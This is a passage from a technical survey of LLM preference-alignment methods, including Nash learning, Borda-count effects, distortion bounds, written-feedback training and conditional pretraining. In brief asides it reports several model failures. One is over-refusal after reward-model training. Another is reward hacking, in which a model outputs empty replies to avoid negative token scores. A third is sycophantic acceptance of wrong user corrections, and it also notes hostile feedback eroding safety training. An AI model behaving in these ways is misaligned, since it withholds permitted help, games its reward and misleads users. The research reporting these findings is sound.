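*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite result with Llama models. According to Shi and colleagues, PPO consistently beat DPO on benchmarks when it used large batches, rescaled its estimates of how much better each reply was than expected, and slowly updated the reference policy towards the trained one. They interpret this as the case of a perfect reward and a limited policy. That seems reasonable for APPS, a set of programming problems where tests check whether the code works. It is less convincing for SafeRLHF, the study's other benchmark, because no comparable test can check whether a reply is safe. That PPO needed those adjustments also suggests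 that optimisation quality mattered as much as model capacity.

The results in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) are easier to reconcile with the table. With Tulu 2 models, PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model.

Once the results are known, one can attribute any win for DPO to a weak reward model and any win for PPO to a weak policy. Raheja and Pochhi instead attribute PPO's advantage on narrow datasets to coverage, an explanation that doesn't require either model to have limited capacity. A convincing test would deliberately weaken one model and predict the winner in advance, as the GPT-2 experiments did, but would use larger models and include PPO.

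In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the policy was probably the weaker model, since enlarging it helped far more than enlarging the reward model. According to the table, two-stage training should do better in that case, and training with a separate reward model did do better. But it used online DPO, which can fail to overcome a weak policy, as Shi and colleagues' example shows. The win was therefore more likely due to limited data than to limited capacity.

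## Nash learning: training on pairwise preferences without a single score

In comparing DPO with two-stage training, Shi and colleagues assume that a true reward exists, even if neither model can represent it. When a dataset pools the judgements of people who disagree, there may be no such reward. Nash learning avoids this assumption by training the policy on preferences between pairs of replies, without giving any reply a score of its own.

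### A cycle that no score can represent

Suppose a third of people rank three replies in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, a cycle known as the Condorcet paradox. A score that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, some set of scores matches every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. This holds whether or not the scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit.

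A less symmetrical cycle shows what a reward model does with such data. Let A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 60% of the time, and C beat A 60% of the time. (Pooling alone can't quite produce these numbers. Someone with a fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts, so the percentages could add up to at most 200, and here they add up to 210. At least a tenth of the judgements must come from people who go round in circles themselves, perhaps because they judge different pairs on different grounds.)

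If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit scores A at 0.42, C at 0 and B at −0.42.

| Verdict | Actual frequency | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 70% |
| B beats C | 60% | 40% |
| C beats A | 60% | 40% |

The fitted score gets two of the three majority preferences wrong, while the order A, B, C would get only one wrong. A policy that maximised this score would always answer A, even though 60% of people prefer C to A.

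Nash learning treats the problem as a game. Two players each choose a reply, and a randomly chosen person picks the winner. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. Here, both players choose A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 2/3. Against that mixture, each reply wins this often:

A: 1/6 · 50% + 1/6 · 90% + 2/3 · 40% = 50%

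B: 1/6 · 10% + 1/6 · 50% + 2/3 · 60% = 50%

C: 1/6 · 60% + 1/6 · 40% + 2/3 · 50% = 50%

No single reply wins more than half the time against the Nash equilibrium mixture, so no other mixture of replies can either. In a three-way cycle, each reply's probability in the equilibrium is proportional to the winning margin between the other two replies. A beats B by 80 points and the other two margins are 20, so C is four times as likely as either A or B.

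Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single reply rather than a mixture if and only if that reply beats every other by a majority. This holds even if the other replies beat one another in a cycle.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The method replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two replies and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. They built one by prompting a language model to pick the better of two summaries, then fine-tuning it on human comparisons. The policy still depends on a learned preference model and can still exploit that model's mistakes.

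The goal is the policy π with the best result against its toughest rival:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

To keep the policy near the reference policy π₀, they charge each player for moving away from it. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π, π₀) + τ · KL(π′, π₀),

and the game then has exactly one equilibrium. The coefficient τ plays the same role as β in the standard pipeline.

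Their algorithm, Nash-MD, takes its name from mirror descent, which improves a distribution in small steps while keeping it close to the previous one. With a step size of η, each update has two parts:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ).
2. Raise the probability of replies that beat the blend: new π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m)).

In the A-B-C example, suppose the policy and the reference policy both start with equal probabilities. If a reply ties with itself, A wins 60% of the time against the blend, C wins 50% and B wins 40%. The first update therefore favours A, as the reward model does. But A does well mainly by beating B, and B is becoming rarer. Once B's share of the blend falls below one sixth, C does better than A, whereas a fixed reward model would still favour A.

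Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates, with a suitable schedule of step sizes, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The proof covers exact updates to a table of probabilities. With the τ of 0.008 from their experiments, the bound is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates, which is too loose to be much use.

For a language model, "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" approximates the updates with a policy gradient. The current policy writes one reply, and a blend of the current and reference policies writes another. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first reply wins, minus one half and a KL penalty. If people are available to compare the two replies, their choices can replace the preference model.

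The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using T5X models. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compared the finished policies. The table gives the win rates against an ordinary RLHF policy.

| Reference policy's share of the training opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0% (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
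| 100% (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

The version with a 12.5% share beat all 13 other policies in the study. The version trained only against the reference policy did worst, even against that policy. It won 94.3% of those comparisons, while RLHF won 99.0%. Perhaps a policy that already beats a weak opponent nearly every time gets too little signal to improve further.

Munos and colleagues warn that this comparison of Nash learning and RLHF isn't fair, because one used a preference model and the other a reward model. Their preference model was slightly more accurate on held-out human comparisons than a reward model of the same size, at about 78% against 76%. The experiment also doesn't test the argument about cycles, because one policy beat all the others in PaLM 2's judgments, and a single score could have identified that policy as the best.

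### Self-play with win rates

Training two policies against each other is often unstable, and two large models take up a lot of memory. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single policy can train against itself instead. Because the game is symmetric, two players that start with the same policy and follow the same update rule will always have the same policy.

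Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) samples several replies to a prompt, has a judge compare them, and uses each reply's win rate against the others as its reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then update the policy. If SPO samples four replies and one of them beats two of the other three, that reply's reward is 2/3. The same reply could get a lower reward later, when the policy's other replies have improved.

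The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies from training. If the update rule's total regret (its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) after T rounds is R, no rival policy can beat this average by more than 2R/T, on a scale where always winning is 1 and always losing is −1. For suitable update rules, R/T shrinks towards zero as training continues. In theory, allowing for cyclic preferences does little harm when there are none, because the method converges faster when one option clearly beats all the others, with an error that falls roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

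Swamy, Dann and colleagues ran their experiments on small choice problems and simulated robots, and left language models to later work. They compared SPO with a reward model that they kept retraining on new comparisons:

- With three options and three groups of judges whose pooled preferences formed a cycle, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly. The policy trained on a reward model usually settled on one option.
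- When preferences followed a true reward, SPO learned as fast as the reward-model method or faster.
- When the researchers reversed some labels at random, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, because it had no fitted model to average out the noise.
- When a robot had to collect as much reward as possible but hold back in the last quarter of each run, SPO succeeded consistently and the reward-model method often failed.

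The last result matters less for language models, because a language reward model takes the whole reply as input. The reward model in that result scored each moment separately, so it couldn't represent a rule about the whole run.

Another experiment used cyclic preferences over where a simulated robot called Ant ended up. Any final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre won. As training went on, the robot's final position kept moving in a circle. Averaged over training, these positions match the equilibrium, which spreads over all directions. But a developer who kept only the latest policy would have a robot that goes to one place, and another policy could easily beat it.

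Some methods from earlier sections are similar to Nash learning. Munos and colleagues note that an online version of IPO approximates a Nash equilibrium through self-play. Swamy, Dann and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF or DPO might do the same on average, if developers collected comparisons of the current policy's replies and refitted the reward often enough.

### What a Borda count rewards

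Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks replies by their Borda count, or average win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. In the A-B-C example, A beats B 90% of the time and C 40% of the time, an average of 65%. The fitted predictions of 70% and 60% are both wrong but have the same average.

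The average depends on which replies people compare. If fewer than one in six of the sampled replies are B, C gets the highest score instead of A, even though people's preferences are the same. Adding many paraphrases of B to a dataset can therefore change the winner from C to A. Exact copies of a reply don't change the Nash equilibrium, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can.

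Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win can claim to prefer B to C, which lowers C's average without changing A's.

Some developers replace the individual judgements of each pair with the majority vote before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, each reply wins one contest, so all three tie, and A's 90% victory counts no more than a 60% one.

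As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the reward model but have it estimate a range of scores for each reply. They tested this on Anthropic's public dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. When the researchers ranked replies by the low end of the estimated range, the rate for the combined data fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Better reward models can therefore handle some kinds of disagreement without a game.

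### How much average welfare each method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by their worst cases. It assumes that each person values each reply between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability σ(s · (value of A − value of B)), where s measures how closely choices follow values. A method's distortion is the highest average value that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. The best possible distortion is 1.

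The bounds use the quantity

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 when s is large. With unlimited comparisons, the results are:

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | Limited KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D(s) | At least D(s) |
| Nash learning | Exactly D(s) | Exactly D(s) |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D(s) and at most D(s)²; at least (1 − o(1)) · s as s grows | At least e^(Ω(s)), so it can grow exponentially |

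Here o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as s grows. The bound for RLHF assumes at least three possible replies, and the bound for any method assumes many.

If people choose a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and D(s) is about 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average value. For RLHF without a KL limit, the proven guarantee is 18%.

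No method can do better than D(s) because comparisons hide how much people care. Suppose s is 4.6 and about 19% of people value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A and the majority slightly prefers any other reply, so every comparison comes out at 50–50. A's average value is 0.19 and every other reply's is 0.08, but no amount of this data would show that A is better.

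Nash learning achieves the bound because the policy it produces must win at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the best possible one. Since win rates depend on values, its average value can't be too far below that of the best policy.

The exponential result for RLHF requires a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Suppose most comparisons involve a reply C that the reference policy hardly ever writes. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how they do against C. A small minority that loves B can raise B's score above A's, even if A is worth far more on average. The KL limit keeps the policy from using C, so it has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B, the worse reply. Gölz and colleagues also show that if the two replies in a pair aren't sampled independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any given s.

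In practice, developers often compare replies written by the reference policy, which avoids this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is in that case, since only the lower bound from the case without a KL limit is known to apply. Their analysis also covers one prompt at a time and lets the policy take any form. It therefore gives a good reason to prefer Nash learning when comparisons come from other models, but a weaker one when they come from the reference policy.

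### How often preferences form cycles

The case for Nash learning would be stronger if cycles were common in real data. Liu, Long and colleagues found by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three replies produce a cycle. They also proved that if at least three people rank n replies at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This holds even if some replies are more popular than others, within fixed limits.

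A language model can write practically unlimited replies, so by this reasoning some cycle is almost inevitable. But many of those cycles may involve replies that people like about equally, in which case it hardly matters how a reward model ranks them. Real rankings also aren't random, since most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one.

Preference datasets are poor evidence for or against cyclic preferences. InstructGPT's labellers each ranked a whole set of replies, so no single labeller's data could contain a cycle. Most comparisons also had only one judge. To test a model designed for cyclic preferences, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) had to construct cycles from UltraFeedback by switching criteria between pairs, such as judging one pair by honesty and the next by helpfulness. This produced four test sets of only 216 to 363 examples each.

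Cycles may be more of a problem with AI judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied repeated forced choices by language models and found cycles. A mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

### The cost of pairwise judging and the trouble with convergence

Comparing every pair of replies takes many more judgements than scoring each reply once. A developer can compare fewer pairs, as few as one per update in Munos and colleagues' method, but this makes each estimated win rate noisier. Swamy, Dann and colleagues also acknowledge that a preference model needs at least two replies to a prompt before it can score either.

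*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids training the policy. It samples N replies from the reference policy, has a preference model compare them, and looks for the equilibrium of the game among those N. Its Nash Mirror Descent algorithm replaces a compute-heavy exact calculation with a series of simple updates and has the same error bound. But the number of comparisons still grows with the square of N, and the developer has to run them again for every new prompt.

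Convergence is harder to fix. When preferences form a cycle, a policy that plays against itself can keep changing without settling. A does well when B is common, C does well when A takes over, and B does well again when C takes over. The average over training may settle while the current policy keeps circling, as the Ant robot did. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) notes that SPO's guarantee covers an even mixture of all the policies from training, whereas Nash-MD's covers the last one. Running such a mixture would mean storing thousands of copies of a large language model, which is hardly practical.

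*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) considers players who learn only from the outcomes of the moves they try. If a player can't see its opponent's moves, the average strategy's error can fall as t^(−1/2) after t rounds, but the best high-probability rate for the latest strategy is t^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 10,000 rounds for the average strategy and 100 million for the latest. If the player can see its opponent's moves, the latest strategy can also reach the t^(−1/2) rate.

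Preference training meets this condition because the developer has both replies. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) also achieves the best possible dependence on the number of available moves, up to logarithmic factors. But every possible reply counts as a move, so these guarantees are much more useful for choosing among a few dozen sampled replies than for training a whole language model.

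A more practical remedy is to keep each new policy close to both the previous policy and the reference policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) does this with a second KL penalty, in a version of Nash learning for models that generate images. Nash-MD's blended opponent has a similar purpose. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, mixing a small share of the reference policy into the opponent worked better than pure self-play.

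### Whether people want a lottery

Voting theorists call the equilibrium mixture a maximal lottery and studied it for decades before anyone applied it to language models. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes the view that, in this form, "nothing could be fairer than the use of lottery." *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends maximal lotteries for alignment because they pick the majority winner if there is one and are unaffected by duplicate options.

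That defence makes sense for an election, where one result binds everybody. A chatbot can give different people different replies, so it could try to find out what each user wants. A lottery instead gives every user the same odds, so in the A-B-C example someone whose favourite is A gets it only one time in six. For questions with a correct answer, random variation in the substance of the reply would be a fault.

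Nash learning also protects users with minority preferences only when there is no majority winner. Most users of the college-admissions chatbot prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy never mentions the grant. RLHF fails in the same way.

With three possible replies, Nash learning can treat a minority worse than RLHF does. Suppose 51% of people rank the replies X, Y, Z, 48% rank them Y, Z, X, and 1% rank them Z, Y, X. X beats each of the others with 51% of the vote, so the Nash policy always answers X, which 49% of people like least. RLHF would choose Y, which is everyone's first or second choice, because it has the highest Borda count. Y's average win rate is 74%, compared with 51% for X. Halpern and colleagues describe this preference for broadly acceptable replies as characteristic of the Borda count, and note the usual complaint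 that it favours bland ones.

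## Feedback in words instead of a choice between two replies

Nash learning changes how a policy learns from people's choices, but people still supply only choices. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable (about 0.47 bits if one reply had a 90% chance of being chosen). In a written comment, a person can also give the reason for their preference, and several training methods are designed to pass that reason on to the policy.

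Suppose a user asks a model when the Berlin Wall fell, and it replies, "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1988, and crowds crossed into West Berlin that night." The year should be 1989. An annotator who compares this with "It came down in November 1989" will probably choose the second reply, but the label doesn't show whether the year or the length decided the choice. DPO would push down the probability of the whole first reply, including the parts that were right. The comment "the date is wrong" points much more directly to the mistake, although it doesn't supply the right year.

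Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much written feedback helps a model correct an answer. They took a strong model's answers to difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each, such as a database command that deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the flawed answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

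| Feedback in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the smaller model that there was an error raised its score by 10 points, and giving it a full correction raised it by 32. Neither model was trained on the feedback, so these figures show only what a model can do with a comment in its prompt. It is harder to make the improvement last once the comment is removed.

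### Rewriting the reply and imitating the rewrite

An early solution was to have the model rewrite its reply and then train on the rewrite. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used this method to train GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts:

1. A model summarises a post, and a person describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
2. The model writes five new summaries, with the post, the old summary and the criticism in its prompt.
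3. The model estimates how likely each new summary is to have dealt with the criticism, and the researchers keep the best one.
4. GPT-3 trains to write that summary when given only the post.

In the Berlin example, a good rewrite would repeat the sentence with "1989" in place of "1988". Suppose the policy gives "1988" a probability of 0.6 at that point and "1989" a probability of 0.3. Training raises the probability of every token in the rewrite, but most were already likely, so the probability of "1989" rises most. The probability of "1988" falls only because the probabilities of all possible tokens at that point must sum to 1. If the rewrite also changes the style, the policy learns that too.

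The method's theory starts from a target distribution proportional to exp(β · score), where a larger β favours the best replies more strongly. Training should weight each rewrite by its target probability divided by its probability of being written. Scheurer and colleagues couldn't compute the second probability, so they treated it as the same for every rewrite. They then let β go to infinity, which leaves only the top-scoring rewrite.

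With 5,000 posts, human judges preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% for fine-tuning on the human summaries and 27.3% for fine-tuning on the model's first attempts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead over fine-tuning on human summaries may be due to chance.

Much of the improvement in the rewrites also came from asking for another attempt. Rewrites without criticism beat the original summaries 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for rewrites with criticism and 69.1% when the model also chose the best of five. Even those chosen rewrites addressed the main criticism only 57.4% of the time.

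This method needs a language model to judge the rewrites, but it doesn't need a reward model trained on comparisons. However, Scheurer and colleagues got their best result when they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned policy. The chosen summaries beat human summaries 50.8% of the time, which suggests that the models learned different things from the comments and the comparisons.

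### A reward model that writes a correction

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, keep the reward model but have it produce text instead of a score. They describe this as language feedback, but nobody writes any comments. The data consists of ordinary preference pairs, and the reward model trains on

loss = −log P(winner | prompt, loser) − log P(winner | prompt, winner).

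The first term trains the model to turn a rejected reply into the preferred one, and the second trains it to leave a preferred reply unchanged. The human label still carries at most one bit, but the method gets more from the pair by using the full text of the preferred reply as a target.

Reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards, so a program compares the policy's reply with the reward model's version. Each token gets +1 until the two first differ. From there on, the program compares each token in the policy's reply with the one the reward model would write next, given the reply so far. A mismatch gets −1 and a match gets 0. In the Berlin example, "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November" would get +1 per token, "1988" would get −1, and the rest would get 0 if it matched what the reward model would write. This only works if the reward model has learned the right year from its pretraining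 or from other pairs. The rule also penalises harmless differences in wording.

The researchers tested the method on safety conversations and two kinds of summary, using Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO with the new reward model beat PPO with an ordinary one 76.9% of the time on average. Its average win rate was about 71% against DPO and about 77% against fine-tuning on the best of eight replies.

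In the safety tests, training with an ordinary reward model made Llama2-7B refuse too much, and its score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With token scores, it fell only to −4.03, and the replies were also safer. When Zhou and colleagues summed the token scores into one number per reply, helpfulness fell to −8.22. But this version beat ordinary PPO about 74% of the time across the three tasks, so most of the overall gain doesn't depend on scoring individual tokens.

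Without the positive scores, Llama2-7B produced an empty reply 86% of the time, because a reply with no tokens can't lose any points.

### Self-distillation: learning from a better-informed copy

Self-distillation trains a model to match its own predictions from a prompt that includes the feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call the model with feedback in its prompt the "self-teacher". It doesn't write a new reply. Instead, it calculates how likely each token of the original reply would be, given the feedback. The loss is

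sum over positions of KL(π(next token | prompt, reply so far), π(next token | prompt, feedback, reply so far)),

with the second distribution held fixed during each update. For any token, the training signal is the logarithm of its probability with feedback divided by its probability without.

In the Berlin example, suppose "the date is wrong" lowers the probability of "1988" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises that of "1989" from 0.3 to 0.8. The signals are log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 and log(0.8/0.3) = +0.98. Most other tokens have signals near zero, although "9" and "November" may lose a little probability because the comment could refer to them too. The policy learns about the year without imitating a new sentence. If the comment doesn't make the right year more probable, the policy can learn to avoid "1988" but not what to write instead.

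Hübotter and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback came from programs, as error messages and failed tests. If the model had solved a problem in another attempt, the prompt also included that solution.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO, using only test results as rewards | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful answers | 42.7% |
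| Self-distillation | 48.8% |

Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's answers resembles the rewriting method, and it needed twice as many generated answers as self-distillation. The models trained on the problems they were tested on, with half of the final tests visible during training. The comparison between methods is fair, but the scores don't measure how well the models would do on new problems.

The written feedback also accounted for only part of the gain. Self-distillation reached 39.9% after 60 steps with error messages alone, 42.6% with only the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) provides stronger evidence that criticism itself helps. Giving the self-teacher a step-by-step critique of each attempt beat self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11.

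The method has no separate reward model, although the programming experiments still used tests to identify correct solutions. The self-teacher can cause problems because it shares its parameters with the policy, as a model that judges its own replies does. When Hübotter and colleagues let the self-teacher change freely, accuracy never exceeded 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Keeping it close to the starting model raised the best accuracy to 50.6%.

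Too much information in the self-teacher's prompt can also do harm. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a model expressed much less doubt when its prompt included a full solution. It used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 9 times per answer, compared with 183 times without the solution. Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to match these confident predictions cut its performance on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by about 40%, because the model learned to sound sure without the information that justified it. Leaving the worked reasoning out of the solution reduced the damage, so a short comment like "the date is wrong" is probably less risky.

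### The model has to understand the comment

A comment is useful only if the model can act on it, while a pairwise label works the same way however capable the model is. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and no smaller version exceeded 8.2%. Current small models are much better, but self-distillation still did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

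Larger models don't always use feedback well either. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that even models such as Claude 3.7 resisted corrections. The study ruled out several explanations, including the models' confidence and the difficulty of the reasoning, but didn't find the cause. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.

### Learning from users' follow-up messages

Paying people to write comments is expensive, but chatbot users often write them for free. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, users gave feedback while trying again to get a better answer. After the fifth turn, the figure was 83%.

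Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the unsatisfactory replies using this feedback, then used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrites. They discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. The feedback still becomes a pairwise label, but the preferred reply is written using the user's comment. In a test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out which step looked wrong without correcting it, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

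*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies self-distillation to the user's next message, without a rewrite or a reward model. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" become much less likely. If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 times 4, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from the message.

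There is a simple reason why this can work. If the model conditions on the message correctly, Bayes' rule gives

log(π(reply | prompt, message) / π(reply | prompt)) = log(P(message | prompt, reply) / P(message | prompt)).

A reply therefore becomes less likely if it makes the user's message more surprising, and more likely if it does the opposite. When the message is a complaint, this gives the right result only if the model treats it as guidance for a better answer, as the prompt instructs. Without that instruction, the complaint would be evidence that the reply was bad, and bad replies would become more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, the log-ratio equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term.

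Four models were trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. With randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7%, and the mathematics and coding score fell to 13.4%. The gains are small, but the conversations were with older GPT models, so Qwen was learning from complaints about another model's replies.

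Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more sceptical in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had drawn complaints, with or without the complaint in its prompt, and fine-tuned smaller models on the results. For Mistral-7B trained on WildChat requests, including the complaint raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. It lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 51.66 to 31.80. Training a model to guess what users haven't said they want may make it worse at following clear instructions.

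Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that AI judges miss some of the benefit of feedback. They looked at planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when it had feedback. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of these cases, perhaps because errors that one model can't find alone are also hard for a similar model to notice. In real conversations the figure was 34%, but the automatic check for resolved complaints agreed poorly with human annotators. Biased judging could explain part of the WildBench result, because GPT-4 scored the responses, but nobody has repeated the training with better judges.

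### Mistaken, hostile and private messages

Users' corrections can be wrong. If the model had correctly written "1989" and the user replied that the date was wrong, a self-teacher inclined to agree would lower the probability of "1989". Training would then make the mistake permanent and could spread it to all the model's conversations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users' complaints that ChatGPT tends to accept corrections whether or not they are right.

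Even a reasonable complaint may apply only to the person who made it. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, other users who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample of real feedback, a model classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

Praise can be worse than criticism as a training signal. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with requests they should have refused. Someone could also give such praise deliberately. In simulations by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model learned a user's preferred style within 50 interactions, reaching a win rate of over 85% against its original version. That speed would also help a user trying to weaken the model's safety training.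 The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from hostile feedback, and suggest adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt. Jin and colleagues' filter is a more direct defence, but it brings back the reward model and its errors.

Feedback from ordinary conversations also raises privacy problems. Unlike a paid annotator, who writes comments for training, a user who corrects a medical history or a child's name is only trying to get a better answer. With self-distillation, that correction could make the model more likely to repeat the private detail in later replies. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to the chatbot, but a company that trained on all its users' messages would need to get consent from many more people and keep personal details out of the training data.

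## Applying preferences during pretraining or in a separate corrector

Most of the methods described so far retrain a model that has already learned to imitate internet text, including its insults and errors. Developers can also apply preferences earlier, while the model is first learning to predict text, or later, by having a second model correct the first one's answers.

### Marking good and bad text

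Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested the earlier option. Their most successful method, conditional training, has four steps:

1. A program splits each training document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and a scorer rates each one.
2. The program puts a "good" token before segments that score above a threshold and a "bad" token before the others, leaving a random 1% of segments unmarked.
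3. The model trains on all of this text, tokens included, with the ordinary next-word loss.
4. To generate text, the developer starts the model from the "good" token and blocks the "bad" one.

The model can therefore learn facts and grammar from text that it shouldn't imitate. Korbak wrote in online comments that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" token, so most "bad" text was harmless.

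The researchers compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores:

- Filtering keeps only the documents with the best average scores, here the top quarter, and trains on them four times.
- Unlikelihood training imitates the good segments and lowers the probability of each token in the bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's loss by exp(score/β), so the model learns more from better segments.
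- Advantage-weighted regression does much the same, but uses the difference between the score and what the model expected.

The experiments used models of 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid offensive text, to avoid revealing personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the language's official style guide. Conditional training cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was the only method with one of the best trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability on all three tasks. Ability was measured by how closely a model's predictions matched GPT-3's. Filtering produced code that followed the style guide slightly better, but it reduced general ability more on two of the tasks. Models given conditional training solved fewer programming problems than those with ordinary pretraining.

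The comparison with filtering wasn't quite like for like, because text was judged by the document for filtering and by the sentence for conditional training. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), calls this an unfortunate mismatch.

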